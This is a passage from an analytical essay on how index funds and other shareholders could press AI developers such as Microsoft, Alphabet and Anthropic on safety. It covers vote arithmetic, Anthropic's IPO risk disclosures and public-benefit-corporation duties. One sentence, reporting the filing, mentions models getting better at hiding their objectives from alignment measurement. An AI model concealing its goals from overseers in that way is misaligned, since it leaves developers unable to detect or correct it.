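The Big Three probably cast about a quarter of the votes at Microsoft. If all three opposed a director and 95% of the other votes were in favour, the director would still win with about 71% of the vote. To deny the director a majority, the Big Three would also need about a third of the other votes. That is plausible if the board had ignored a warning, but unlikely if the attack surprised everyone and the board responded quickly.

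BlackRock and Vanguard would probably support the directors if Microsoft hired an outside reviewer and published a reasonable account. Within a year, the most likely result of investor pressure is a fuller report and a clearer rule about who tells the board. Microsoft is also likely to contain its test systems better, but it would have strong reasons to do that even without investor pressure.

### If it had happened at Alphabet

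Alphabet held its annual meeting on 5 June, so investors would have to wait more than ten months to vote. They could submit a proposal on incident reporting by Christmas, but the founders could defeat it.

During the first week, an index manager could ask the Risk and Compliance Committee to use its power to investigate. This may be the best use of the committee for AI safety so far, and it would leave decisions about particular models to the company. Investors could address the request to the committee's chairman, Roger Ferguson, who also chairs the audit committee.

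Outside shareholders couldn't remove Ferguson. If half of the outside vote went against him in June 2027, he would still win about 84% of the official count with the Class B holders' support. But anyone who calculated the outside vote would see that his share had fallen from an estimated 95% in 2026 to 50%. Ferguson also sits on the boards of two other public companies, which gives him some reason to care what investors think of him.

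### When investors push against safety

Investors can also make a company less careful. In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, 80% of executives said they would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, found higher injury rates at companies that only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers under pressure to meet forecasts may have cut safety spending or pushed employees to work faster. An AI developer under similar pressure could shorten its tests.

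A safety decision can cost an AI developer money. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A shareholder who cared only about profit would have reason to oppose the restriction.

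The filing also gives investors reasons to want more caution. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. As models get better at hiding their objectives, Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment may decline. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk warnings. But such warnings also protect a company from lawsuits by investors who say they weren't told about the risks, so the warnings are weak evidence that the company will spend more on safety.

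Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing tells investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that investors will ask hostile questions on earnings calls if rivals pull ahead.

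Outside shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can sell their shares, which could lower the price and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing and had $131 billion on hand. At a value of $1.4 trillion, raising $100 billion would mean issuing new shares equal to about 7% of those that exist. If the share price halved, Anthropic would have to issue about 14%. Employees who hold shares would also lose money, and some might leave.

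Anthropic's directors have some legal protection because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors must weigh more than shareholders' returns, so they can defend a costly delay without showing that it will pay off for shareholders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors could value the shares less for this reason.

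This balancing duty doesn't require any particular level of safety. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) cites experts who say the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when that benefit becomes costly. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation can sue to enforce the duty. That is a tiny stake in Anthropic, but courts defer to directors who made an informed and disinterested decision, so a suit would probably succeed only in an extreme case.

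Only three companies have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors, according to Fortune's (2026) report on a Harvard paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter. One arrangement failed badly, another has gone through a crisis, and the third is Anthropic's.

Index funds are less likely than other shareholders to punish a developer for being careful, because they can't sell in protest and they own many of the rivals that would gain its customers. Their usual support for management could help a careful board. If an activist investor tried to replace a Microsoft director for delaying a model, and the Big Three backed the director, the activist would need about two-thirds of the other votes to win.
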